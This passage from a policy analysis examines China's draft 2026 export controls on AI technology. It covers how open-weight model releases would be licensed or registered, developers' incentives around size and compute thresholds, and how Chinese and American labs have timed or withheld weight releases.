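Some AI entries are on the prohibited list, so no licence is available for them. Item 266501J covers large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service. The Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bears on national security, the main arteries of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. The law ranks core data above a broader category called "important data", and the ban names only core data.

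A general model trained on public web pages is unlikely to raise this problem. A model fine-tuned for a specific customer, such as a power-grid operator, on that customer's internal records is more likely to. The developer couldn't rely on the automatic licence for open releases to publish the fine-tuned version, but it could presumably still publish the version from before the fine-tuning.

The draft also sets two levels of control for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software. It would ban exports of high-performance agents built specifically or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). It would restrict exports of other advanced agents under item 266505X. Token Runner lists the markers for these restricted agents: breaking a task into at least 20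 steps, running at least 60 agents at once, and using at least 200 tools.

Those numbers describe a whole system more than a weights file. A developer that publishes weights but not its agent software might need to check only the model. If it publishes both, it would have to check each against its own entry. Other restricted entries cover AI chip design at 14 nanometres or below and the technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, but publishing weights discloses neither.

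The cyber entries pose more of a problem for open models. The draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. MOFCOM said the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that non-state groups might obtain it.

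The names of these entries suggest that they cover specialised tools, but strong general models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can also be used for hacking. If officials treated a whole model as malicious-code technology, its developer couldn't export it at all.

The ministries probably don't mean to ban the export of every model that can write malicious code. MOFCOM said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that it wanted to encourage open-source development, and such a ban would contradict both statements. A general model probably belongs under the entry for large models, while a system built to produce new versions of a virus belongs on the prohibited list. Some models fall in between, such as a general model with a lot of extra training on exploiting software flaws, and a developer would be wise to ask the ministry before publishing one.

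### How the draft favours open releases

The announcement excludes technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. The American exclusion for published material is similar, but it counts the first upload itself as publication. The Chinese exclusion covers only what is already public, so a developer would need a licence before uploading an unpublished restricted model.

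MOFCOM promises an automatic licence for that first upload and says developers could "basically" export as soon as they file. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise interprets the draft to mean that models that are already open fall outside the controls and that future open releases can get automatic licences.

If the process works as described, a developer would therefore only need to file a form once and receive the licence before publishing. The weights would then be public, and the exclusion would cover everyone who copied or reposted them. The ministry gave no deadline for issuing the licence and no grounds for refusing one. A developer that published without filing the form would have exported restricted technology without a licence, even if officials would have granted one.

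Open releases are one of several cases that would get automatic licences. The others include sending technology to a Chinese company's own computing centre abroad, having chips made abroad, doing joint research with foreign resources and taking part in international standards work. The ministry also promised extra help for transfers between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body through which China wants to share AI technology and rules.

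China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) defines a technology export as a transfer of technology from inside China to outside. It therefore doesn't apply the controls to selling foreigners API access, apps, websites or software services, even when these use a restricted model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported the exclusion for API access. In June, the US government had taken nearly the opposite position on Anthropic's hosted models.

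The draft would treat the main ways of supplying a restricted model as follows.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Leaves already public weights online | Outside the controls |
| Serves foreign users through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
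| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on another company's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The controls do not cover lightweight versions on phones and laptops, which is a little surprising because those weights do leave China. The ministry may have reasoned that a version small enough for a phone is too weak to matter.

Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to give an unpublished 2.8-trillion-parameter model to one American cloud company to run on its servers, even under a strict contract, but it would get the licence automatically if it published the weights for anyone to download. The 2025 American framework was also, oddly, stricter about limited transfers than about open publication.

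An open developer could use this to get around the ordinary licence by publishing the weights on an automatic licence, then letting the cloud company download them like anyone else. That works well for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, which their developers released under the permissive MIT licence. It works less well for Kimi K3. *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* (李, 2026) explains that Moonshot's licence requires companies that host models for others and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate separate terms. MiniMax set a similar condition for its M3 model. A large cloud company can download the weights but can't lawfully sell access to the model without a deal, and the deal might itself be an export.

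Analysts at Dolphin Research think the draft would hurt most here. Their *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (Huxiu, 2026) argues that the 2-trillion-parameter limit directly covers Moonshot's arrangement to distribute Kimi K3 through Amazon's cloud. It predicts less damage to companies like DeepSeek, which sells access through its own API and publishes under the MIT licence. If they are right, the draft gives Chinese developers a modest commercial reason to use a fully permissive licence, because they would then have no separate deals for officials to review.

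### The registration duty

While the catalogue remains a draft, developers have only to register. MOFCOM requires it in four situations:

- a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad;
- it licenses technology from inside China for use abroad;
- the technology's owner or actual controller changes to a foreign party (which matters for companies thinking of moving abroad);
- the ministry tells a company to register in some other case.

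The last of these lets the ministry extend the duty by notice, somewhat as BIS can with an is-informed letter, but the ministry can require only registration this way.

The list does not name open releases. The closest match is licensing technology for use abroad, because an open licence lets people in every country use the model. The draft offers automatic licences for open-sourcing, which would be pointless if open-sourcing were not an export, and at least two developers have registered open releases. Both facts suggest that the rules cover open releases, though one could argue that the ministry had paid licensing deals in mind.

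The company registers on a ministry website before the export. It has to give its own name and the recipient's, the destination country or region, the technology and its intended use, and the amount it expects to earn. It can list several technologies on one form if they are going to the same recipient, but otherwise it should generally file separately. For an open release, the expected income from the download is zero, and officials presumably accept something like "public release" as the recipient, because otherwise the company would have to file a form for each downloader.

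Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, and can ask the ministries if they aren't sure. The announcement doesn't describe a review of registrations or set a penalty for failing to register. As Token Runner points out, registration is not a licence. A developer has to tell the government what it is about to release, but the announcement doesn't require the government's approval.

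The duty also covers exports that companies had started but not finished by 16 October, a point Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). For an AI developer, an unfinished export might be a hosting agreement signed in September under which the Chinese company had not delivered the weights by that date. Xu also noted that an export control usually isn't an export ban. In the same article, Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm, said the duty could affect cross-border investments and company deals as well as ordinary technology sales.

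Within about a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to a 22 October report by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The report is described in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. The article calls the registration an "approval", which makes it sound more like a licence than it was. People outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, and the registration didn't change that.

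Token Runner reports that MiniMax itself told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed the registration for the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. A listed company can get into serious trouble for misleading the exchange, so its statement is better evidence than a social media post. The report about DeepSeek rests on the state-affiliated account, whose owners have an interest in making the new system look easy.

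Still, the two registrations show that the process can be quick, at least for large and prominent companies. MOFCOM said it had consulted major companies before publishing the draft, so DeepSeek and MiniMax may have had time to prepare. The process could be slower for a small laboratory filing for the first time. The registrations also indicate that developers and officials treat open releases as subject to registration, which was unclear from the four situations in the announcement.

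### Three models under the rules

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the size limit. Brokers quoted in *字节训练5万亿参数模型叠加头部厂商密集迭代，国产大模型加速逼近海外顶尖水平* (2026) described the model as fully open-sourced by 7 August, more than two months before the announcement. The weights were therefore already public, so Moonshot doesn't have to take them down, register them or apply for a licence to leave them online.

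Moonshot's arrangement with Amazon is harder to classify. The announcement excludes public technology from the controls, and the file on Amazon's servers is the same one anyone can download. The exclusion therefore seems to me to cover the arrangement, but officials could argue that Moonshot is licensing commercial rights the public doesn't have, or that a model with a revenue condition was never truly "open source". MiniMax registered both the open release and the overseas licensing of its models, which would be a sensible precaution for Moonshot too.

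Moonshot might train a successor with the same 2.8 trillion parameters, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. The earlier model's publication doesn't cover the new weights, because they are different numbers that nobody outside the company has seen. While the temporary duty lasts, Moonshot has to register before uploading them. Once a final catalogue like the draft takes effect, it would need to file for an automatic licence instead.

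Until it publishes the weights, Moonshot could sell access to the successor through its own API in China without either step. It could get an automatic licence to run the model on its own cloud in Singapore. If it wanted Amazon to host the model before the public release, it would need an ordinary licence, and official review could take up to 45 working days on top of the negotiations. Amazon would probably find it quicker to wait for the release. ByteDance, which was discussing a model of more than 5 trillion parameters in August, could face the same choices if it decided to publish that model's weights.

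It is less clear whether Moonshot would have to file for a successor that differs from Kimi K3 only in its post-training. Moonshot could argue that most of the technology is already public and that it is adding an improvement. But the finished weights would still be new and have more than 2 trillion parameters, so a cautious company would file anyway.

The last example, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, is a smaller model that ranks ninth in the world. Huxiu reports that it has 552 billion parameters, with about 8 billion active when it reads and 16 billion when it writes. Assuming 16 billion active parameters and the same 30 trillion tokens, its training would have taken about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the compute threshold. The analysts don't regard it as a frontier model, so it may well be unrestricted.

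If a model of that size did reach ninth place, it would be restricted on rank alone. Its developer would have to register it now and file for an automatic licence under the final catalogue. If it were ninth on one well-known index and fourteenth on another, the developer would have to decide which index counts, and registering would be less of a burden than guessing wrong.

The timing of the weight release also matters, because the annex's test is based on the model's rank at the time of export. A developer that launches an API two weeks before publishing the weights will know the rank before the upload, because outsiders will have had time to test the model. If a developer publishes the weights on the first day, the model has no public rank yet. The developer could then argue that the model wasn't in anyone's top ten when it left China, even if it ranks ninth a few days later.

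## Would Beijing use its rules to stop open releases?

Under the October draft, Moonshot would have to file with China's commerce ministry before uploading a new Kimi model. The ministry promises to grant the licence automatically but hasn't said what would make it refuse. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is showing it can shut off the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so.

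Beijing could have stopped open releases before October, though. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights by legal or other means. Filings would mainly let officials learn of each large release while they could still prevent it.

### The consultations of June and July 2026

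The commerce ministry spent about a month meeting AI companies before the first reports appeared on 8 July. Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and officials from the state planning agency attended, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed people. Two of them said the talks covered limits on both closed and open models. One said officials also discussed making leaks or theft of AI technology a national-security offence and restricting who can fund AI start-ups. The limits might have applied only to future models.

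Two weeks later the Financial Times reported a more specific option, which TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarises. Foreigners could still use China's most advanced models online but could not download their weights. In practice this would have ended open releases of those models. Companies reportedly warned the ministry that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to win users abroad.

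Legal experts at a May roundtable made the harshest proposal, which Reuters found summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. They proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced technology, and, for the most sensitive frontier models, either a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use. Some later accounts attribute this idea to the ministry. For example, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the ministry's talks as covering options up to a ban on public release. Reuters itself could not learn how the ministry's restrictions would work.

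Another Washington think tank, FDD (2026), describes the ministry's proposals as simple licensing for weaker models and closer control and monitoring for stronger ones. The published draft also treats strong models differently, but it restricts open releases much less than the July reports suggested.

| Idea reported in July | What the October draft does |
|---|---|
| Stop foreigners from downloading the best models' weights | Offers an automatic licence for open releases |
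| Let foreigners keep using those models online | Leaves APIs, apps and websites outside the controls |
| Ban public release of the most sensitive models (the legal experts' idea) | Bans exports only in narrow categories, such as models trained on core data |
| Stop foreign factories from making chips to advanced Chinese designs | Restricts advanced chip design, with automatic licences for manufacturing abroad |

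The companies' warnings may have persuaded the ministry to drop the download ban. Or officials may never have much liked the idea, since people who leak from a consultation tend to mention the most dramatic option. Either way, the draft keeps the basis for a ban. It puts the strongest models on the restricted list but waives the usual review for open releases, so officials could close those models later just by ending the waiver.

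This is why two different readings of the draft can both be reasonable. In October, Vivek Chilukuri wrote in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open models. Responding to similar worries, the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian, quoted in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), said the ministry had explained what it would leave alone in more detail than what it would control. Chilukuri is concerned with what the new powers allow, while Yuyuan Tantian describes how officials say they will use them.

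### What China gains from open models

Foreign developers have built extensively on Chinese weights. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that by March 2026 people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, Chinese open models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, Lawfare reports. OpenRouter's customers shop around for models, so that share probably overstates Chinese models' position in the wider market.

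Free weights can also bring in money. Webster notes that people who use Qwen may buy more of Alibaba's cloud services, and that a famous open release helps a start-up attract investors and staff. TechRepublic reports that demand for Kimi K3 helped Moonshot reach $300 million in annual recurring revenue.

Chinese developers are also short of chips. A company that serves every user from its own data centres needs a lot of hardware, which American export controls make hard to get. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own machines and pay for the computing themselves. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considers this a practical reason for Beijing's support of open models. A ban on downloads that left online access in place would be expensive for the companies, because many of the users who lost the weights would turn to the developers' own servers.

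Official support has helped the industry grow, but Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that this support was not guaranteed to continue. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to CNAS, but also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

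Webster thinks some observers read too much into the first part when they took it as a promise to keep open releases going. Xi set out four views on AI. The first was about openness and the second about security and controllability, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about openness also comes from a 2017 government plan, written before anyone had built a large language model. Xi's officials are supposed to pursue openness and security together, and Webster doesn't think they have decided what to do when the two conflict.

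### Which dangers would change officials' minds?

Webster considers three dangers that might prompt a crackdown. Foreign commentators often mention the first, that dissidents could use an uncensored model to organise against the Communist Party. He finds this unlikely. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China still has to use platforms that check identities and monitor users, whatever software wrote the message. The strongest models also need hardware that can cost millions of dollars to run at full capacity. (Chinese developers train some political discipline into their models too, but people can fine-tune that away, so the control of platforms matters more.)

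Webster takes cyberattacks on China more seriously. But a stronger open model creates a new threat only if some attacker already has the skill, computing power and desire to attack China and lacks only a good enough model. Webster isn't sure such attackers exist. He also cited a joint American and British assessment that placed recent Chinese models well behind the leading ones in hacking ability.

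That assessment was soon out of date. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried in July about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to Chinese software. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that British government testers compared to Mythos 5. At the time, Moonshot had to register before uploading a model of that size, so officials should have known about the release in advance, and they let it go ahead.

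This is the best evidence so far that strong hacking ability alone won't lead Beijing to stop a release, but it has two weaknesses. The British results came out after the weights did, so Chinese officials may not have known how capable the model was. They also feared Mythos partly because Washington might use it against China, and blocking a Chinese model wouldn't prevent that.

Webster next considers the danger of a biological or chemical weapon. Even a laboratory demonstration that a model can help someone build one might frighten China's leaders into acting. But they might consider it enough to require developers to remove dangerous material from training data or train models to refuse such requests. These measures are weaker for open models because users can undo the refusals, so officials who understood this would have more reason to stop an open release.

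Finally, he argues that officials may feel able to wait. If Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, any new danger should appear in the United States first. Beijing could then block the next open release, or copy whatever fix the Americans had found.

That works only if the danger shows up in time. Suppose an American model is found to cause serious harm eight months after its launch. If Chinese developers are six months behind, one of them will probably have published a similar model by then, and nobody can recall it. The warning time shrinks as the Chinese companies catch up. CNAS adds that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, officials may approve the wrong model.

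Webster is wary of predicting a Chinese clampdown. He compares such predictions to the many years American scholars spent asking when China would become a democracy, and suggests studying what the Chinese government does. So far it has allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and now Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Protecting a lead and retaliating against Washington

Beijing could also close its models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as stopping foreign competitors from copying the best Chinese technology. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an unnamed solar executive describes the export-control catalogue as a way of opening up mature technologies while guarding advanced ones. Applied to AI, that approach would mean publishing older models while keeping the newest in China.

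For now China has only a limited lead to protect, because the best American closed models are generally stronger. A company that is behind gains attention by giving its model away. If Chinese companies took the lead, they would be giving rivals something those rivals don't have, so their incentive to publish might weaken. Kimi K3 led one coding leaderboard only briefly, yet according to Jamestown, a Washington research foundation, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be open.

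The draft could also be a form of retaliation, though the commerce ministry says it isn't aimed at any country. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that certain countries were restricting China's research while forcing it to transfer technology, and that updating the catalogue would help stop them from "cherry-picking" the best of it. The ministries had already used the catalogue in 2020 to complicate the forced sale of TikTok.

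Still, a ban on open releases would be a poor way to hurt Washington. American start-ups and researchers would lose cheap models, but OpenAI and Anthropic would no longer face their cheapest competition. Some American officials were already threatening Moonshot over Kimi K3, and a ban would give them part of what they wanted. Chinese developers would also lose the selling point they gained from the June order against Anthropic.

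### How automatic would the licence be?

The early signs from the temporary registration system are encouraging. DeepSeek and MiniMax finished within about a week, and MiniMax's registration covers some models it had not yet released, according to 第一财经's notice of the company's stock exchange filing (2026). Officials can hardly have tested those models thoroughly, especially if MiniMax was still training them. One founder told 财联社 (*DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心*, 2026) that companies had been cautious abroad because they had to guess what the rules allowed. If he is right, a simple filing could even encourage smaller companies to release more models.

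Registration isn't a licence, though, and China has used the word "automatic" before in a slightly different setting. It issues automatic licences for some freely tradable goods, mainly to track quantities, and its trade law has long required officials to grant them. Frontier models would be on the restricted list, where officials normally have discretion. Unless the final rules require the ministry to approve an open release by a set deadline, the developer can rely only on the ministry's promise to approve it.

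Rare earths show how the same ministry behaves when it wants leverage. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for several of these metals and the magnets made from them. Applications piled up, and within two months some foreign car factories had run out of magnets and paused production. In October, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the ministry extended its controls to certain products made abroad with Chinese rare earths and to the technology for processing them. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* reports that Cui defended those rules as a reciprocal response to a new American export rule. In November, after Trump and Xi had met, Beijing suspended the October rules for a year.

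The comparison has limits. An analysis on the site Personal Learnings explains that Beijing controls rare earths under a 2020 law on dual-use items, which it has used for retaliation, while the technology catalogue is a separate and usually quieter system that dates from 2001. The ministry also never promised automatic licences for magnets. And delaying a licence gives Beijing much more leverage with magnets, because a factory needs new shipments every month, while someone who has already downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it indefinitely as its successor awaits a licence.

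So Beijing will probably grant the automatic licence almost automatically in normal times. It would be unwise to count on that during a serious trade dispute, or in the week after someone used a Chinese open model to help attack a Chinese power grid.

### How outsiders would notice a change

The final catalogue will be the easiest evidence to check. If it drops the automatic licence for open releases, or grants it only after a security review, the policy has changed. A deadline for approval would suggest that Beijing still intends to allow open releases.

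After that, the evidence will mostly come from the companies. In *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written before the draft came out, Gradient Flow expected the first real signal to be how the large Chinese laboratories release their next models. It advised businesses that depend on those models to keep a backup provider.

Registration took about a week for DeepSeek and MiniMax, so if a well-known company were still waiting after two months, officials would probably be doing more than recording the release. MiniMax might have to tell its shareholders about a long delay, but a private company could keep quiet. A refusal may never become public, since officials can ask a company to withdraw its application and the company has good reasons not to complain.

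When a company doesn't release a model's weights, it is easy to misread the reason. Alibaba offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API, and Webster thinks it did so for business reasons. It then returned to publishing weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8. A single missing release is therefore weak evidence of government intervention. The evidence would be stronger if a company announced a release date for the weights and let it pass without explanation, while still selling foreigners online access to the same model. If several competing laboratories did this in the same month, a government instruction would be the most likely cause.

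## How would developers respond to a licence requirement?

A company that doesn't release a model on the planned date may be following a government's instructions, or it may have decided that publishing is no longer worthwhile. Working out what a developer would do in its own interest under different rules can help distinguish these cases. For now, this analysis leaves aside the option of releasing from another country.

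Suppose a company has finished training a model and learns that publishing the weights will soon require a licence. It could:

- publish before the rule takes effect;
- apply for a licence, and publish if it gets one;
- publish a smaller or weaker model that doesn't need a licence;
- sell access through its own service now and leave the weights for later;
- keep the model closed for good.

It could also publish without a licence and risk the penalty.

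### A worked comparison

Publishing a model's weights brings a developer new users, investors and staff, but it also lets other companies host the model and take away paying customers. If publishing would be less profitable than keeping the model closed, the developer will keep it closed whatever the export rules are.

If V is positive and the company applies for a licence, its expected gain is:

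value of applying = p × (V − D) − F

Here p is the chance of getting the licence, D is the value lost while waiting, and F is the cost of the application. A company that is refused a licence still has its closed model, so it loses only F.

In this invented example, publishing a model on the planned date is worth $100 million to its developer. Each month of delay reduces that value by $10 million because newer models come out. Publishing a much smaller model, which needs no licence, is worth $40 million.

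| Rule | Chance of a licence | Lost by waiting | Cost of applying | Value of publishing or applying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Not needed | 0 | 0 | 100 | Publish |
| Automatic licence | 98% | 2 | 1 | 95 | File and publish |
| Case-by-case review | 50% | 30 | 5 | 30 | Publish the smaller model |
| Ban | 0% | n/a | n/a | n/a | Publish the smaller model, if the ban allows it |

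An automatic licence that takes a week hardly changes anything. If the review takes three months and the chance of approval is 50%, the company does better to publish the smaller model. It would apply only if it thought its chance of approval was above about 64%. Even if officials cut the review to one month, applying would be worth only 40, the same as publishing the smaller model, if they still refused half of all applications.

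This result depends heavily on the company being able to release the smaller model without a licence. If it had nothing to publish without one, it would apply if its chance of approval were above about 7%, because applying costs little compared with the possible gain. A strict review would therefore lead many developers to release weaker models if it covered only the largest models, but to apply for licences if it covered nearly all models.

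The application cost matters more for releases that earn little. A university group that would earn only 5 from a release would not spend 5 on lawyers for a 50% chance of approval, however useful the model might be to other researchers.

Announcing a strict rule months ahead could also cause a burst of hurried releases that nobody can recall. Suppose the company could cut its testing short and publish before the rule takes effect, and that this rushed release would be worth 80. The company would prefer that to releasing the smaller model or applying for a licence. A rule that takes effect at once avoids this problem. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic and China's registration duty both took effect immediately.

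### What would a violation cost?

In January 2025 an inflation adjustment raised the maximum US civil fine to $374,474 per violation. The alternative maximum, twice the value of the transaction, has little effect when the download is free.

How much fines would deter a developer depends on what counts as a violation. If one upload is one violation, the fine is tiny next to a gain of $100 million. If each foreign download is a separate export, 10,000 downloads could bring fines of about $3.7 billion. No court has had to decide how to count violations.

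Prison terms for wilful violations and export bans are harder than fines to treat as a business expense. For a company that sells AI services abroad and buys or ships advanced hardware, an export ban could cost far more than a model release would bring in.

A developer also couldn't hide an unlicensed release the way smugglers hide chips, because it would want everyone to know about the release. It might still dispute whether the model was above the compute threshold, since outsiders can't work out how many tokens the model was trained on. But a large American company would probably not publish without a licence if it clearly needed one.

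### Why thresholds attract models just below them

Releasing the smaller model in the example would lose most of the value of the release. A developer can often avoid a threshold while losing much less.

Suppose a developer plans a model with 2.2 trillion parameters, and China's final catalogue restricts models with 2 trillion or more. The developer could instead train one with 1.9 trillion, which would probably be only slightly weaker, so say publishing it is worth 95 instead of 100. Under case-by-case review, applying for a licence for the larger model has an expected value of only 30, so the developer will almost certainly shrink the model. With an automatic licence, the two choices are worth about the same, so it has little reason to shrink the model.

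A compute threshold is even easier to stay below, because a developer can stop training a little early. For example, cutting the training tokens by about 5% would bring a planned run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations under a threshold of 10^26.

Developers can also look for designs that get more out of whatever the rule doesn't count. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, is a "looped transformer" (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). An ordinary model passes each token through each layer once, while a looped one passes it through some layers several times, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. If layers holding half of a model's active parameters ran three times, training would take about twice as many operations as the usual rule of thumb suggests. The extra operations would count towards a compute threshold but not a size threshold.

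There is no sign that Z.ai chose this design to avoid a rule. GLM-5.4 has about 750 billion parameters, well short of 2 trillion. But if larger models faced stricter legal requirements, designs like this would become more attractive.

The draft's ranking test restricts the world's top ten models, so developers have no fixed number to stay below. A developer can't know during training where tenth place will be at release, because that depends on what other companies publish. To be sure of missing the top ten, it would have to make its model clearly worse than others that people can already use, and few people would want it.

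A developer could instead wait for better models to push its model down the ranking. If the release lost 10 in value each month, a five-month wait would leave 50 of the original 100, more than the smaller model is worth. So a strict licence rule based on rank would encourage developers to sell access first and publish the weights months later, provided the model was also below the size and compute limits.

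Shrinking a model also would not help if the restriction is based on its training data. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, the draft would restrict models of any size trained on "important data", the category below core data.

Developers do not yet appear to be keeping models just below the limit of 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, and MiniMax reports 2.74 trillion for M4, launched in December. MiniMax would have had to cut more than a quarter of M4's parameters to get below the limit. This is weak evidence, though, because both companies must have chosen those sizes before the ministries published the draft in October, and open releases would get licences automatically under the draft anyway. Models designed after October will be a better test, especially if the final catalogue is stricter.

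### What American developers did without a licence requirement

No American developer has needed a licence to publish the weights of a general-purpose AI model since January 2025. The American record since then therefore shows how much developers publish, withhold and delay for reasons other than a licence requirement.

In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In August, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss under a permissive licence, its first such release of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It said it wanted people to be able to run models on their own hardware and the world to build on AI made in the United States.

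OpenAI released the weights later than planned. In July Altman had postponed the release for more safety tests, because the company could not take the weights back afterwards. OpenAI then fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that the model still stayed below the level the company classes as high risk.

OpenAI also kept its best model closed. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, it launched the much stronger GPT-5 and sold access to it. A developer facing a strict licence rule could likewise publish only its smaller model, but OpenAI made this choice for its own reasons.

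The release was far below the 10^26-operation threshold. According to OpenAI's model card, training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Even if every chip had run constantly at about its rated speed of 10^15 operations a second, the total would be 7.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in the same month, about a year after launching the model. Again, no export rule required the delay.

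Meta, which had been the best-known American defender of open models, moved away from open releases. In April 2025 it published two of its Llama 4 models but held back the largest, Behemoth. At the end of July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that safety concerns meant Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He gave investors more commercial reasons, saying that the biggest models were becoming impractical for most outsiders to run and wondering whether sharing them would mainly help Meta's competitors.

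His statement came a week after the White House published an action plan that encouraged open models. Export rules on model weights exempted published weights, and nobody was enforcing them. Meta then kept its first Muse Spark models closed, though in August 2026 it was planning to publish Muse Spark 1.2. Someone who looked only at Meta's releases, and wrongly believed that Washington had tightened its rules in July 2025, would have concluded that the rules had kept those models closed.

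Smaller American developers have become more active. In October 2026 the start-up Reflection published Beam, which Brand and Lambert call the strongest American open model under a permissive licence. Beam has 23 billion active parameters and, assuming 30 trillion training tokens, would have used about 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly 4% of the 10^26 threshold. Nvidia also updated one of its mid-sized Nemotron models and released most of the training data. American open developers seem to have stopped far below the threshold because of budgets and commercial plans, and their releases don't cluster just under it.

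### What Chinese developers did before and after October 2026

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were public seven weeks before Chinese ministries announced the draft export controls. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights came out two weeks after the model's launch on 14 August, although its headline suggests that the release and the announcement happened together.

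Z.ai said it used those two weeks for extra safety tests because the model was so capable in cybersecurity, according to a Chinese news report on *GLM-5.3*. This concern was plausible, since Z.ai said the model's hacking ability had grown faster than it expected during post-training. EconoTimes reports that the US testing body CAISI found GLM-5.3 had the strongest cyber skills of the open models it had evaluated. In a test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 completed an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

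Z.ai delayed releasing its weights when no registration duty or licence requirement yet applied. It had attended the commerce ministry's consultations that summer, so official influence can't be ruled out, but its stated reason for the delay fits what outside testers found.

Releases continued after 16 October. By 20 October DeepSeek had published the weights of V4.1-Flash-1017 under the permissive MIT licence, according to Brand and Lambert. MiniMax published a 428-billion-parameter model on 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). On the same day, it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed its registration. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Alibaba opened a small Qwen4 model in early December.

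Developers have been slower to release the weights of their newest large models. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November, it did not publish the weights. Willison quotes its promise to do so "after completing necessary safety hardening". MiniMax also withheld the weights when it launched M4 on 3 December. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports that MiniMax hoped to finish internal and outside safety evaluations within weeks and then release the weights. It also reports that MiniMax had reduced some of the public version's hacking abilities and would give a separate cyber edition only to approved security researchers.

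Developers have delayed releasing weights by a few weeks before. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and Z.ai took two weeks to publish GLM-5.3's. It would be a real change if M4's weights were still unpublished in the spring.

### Was the export draft the cause?

There is good reason to look beyond the Chinese draft to explain why Z.ai held back GLM-5.4's weights. Z.ai first offered the model only to subscribers of its coding plan and said it would open the API after a safety assessment, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). The draft does not cover API access, so it can't explain why Z.ai held back the API too. Safety tests, a shortage of chips, or a wish to sell more subscriptions could explain both decisions.

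A company can also have both safety and commercial reasons for keeping weights private. While M4's weights are private, everyone who wants to use it has to pay MiniMax or one of its partners. Once the weights are public, other companies can host M4 and charge less, if the model's licence permits it. Holding the weights back for a few weeks of safety tests also delays that competition.

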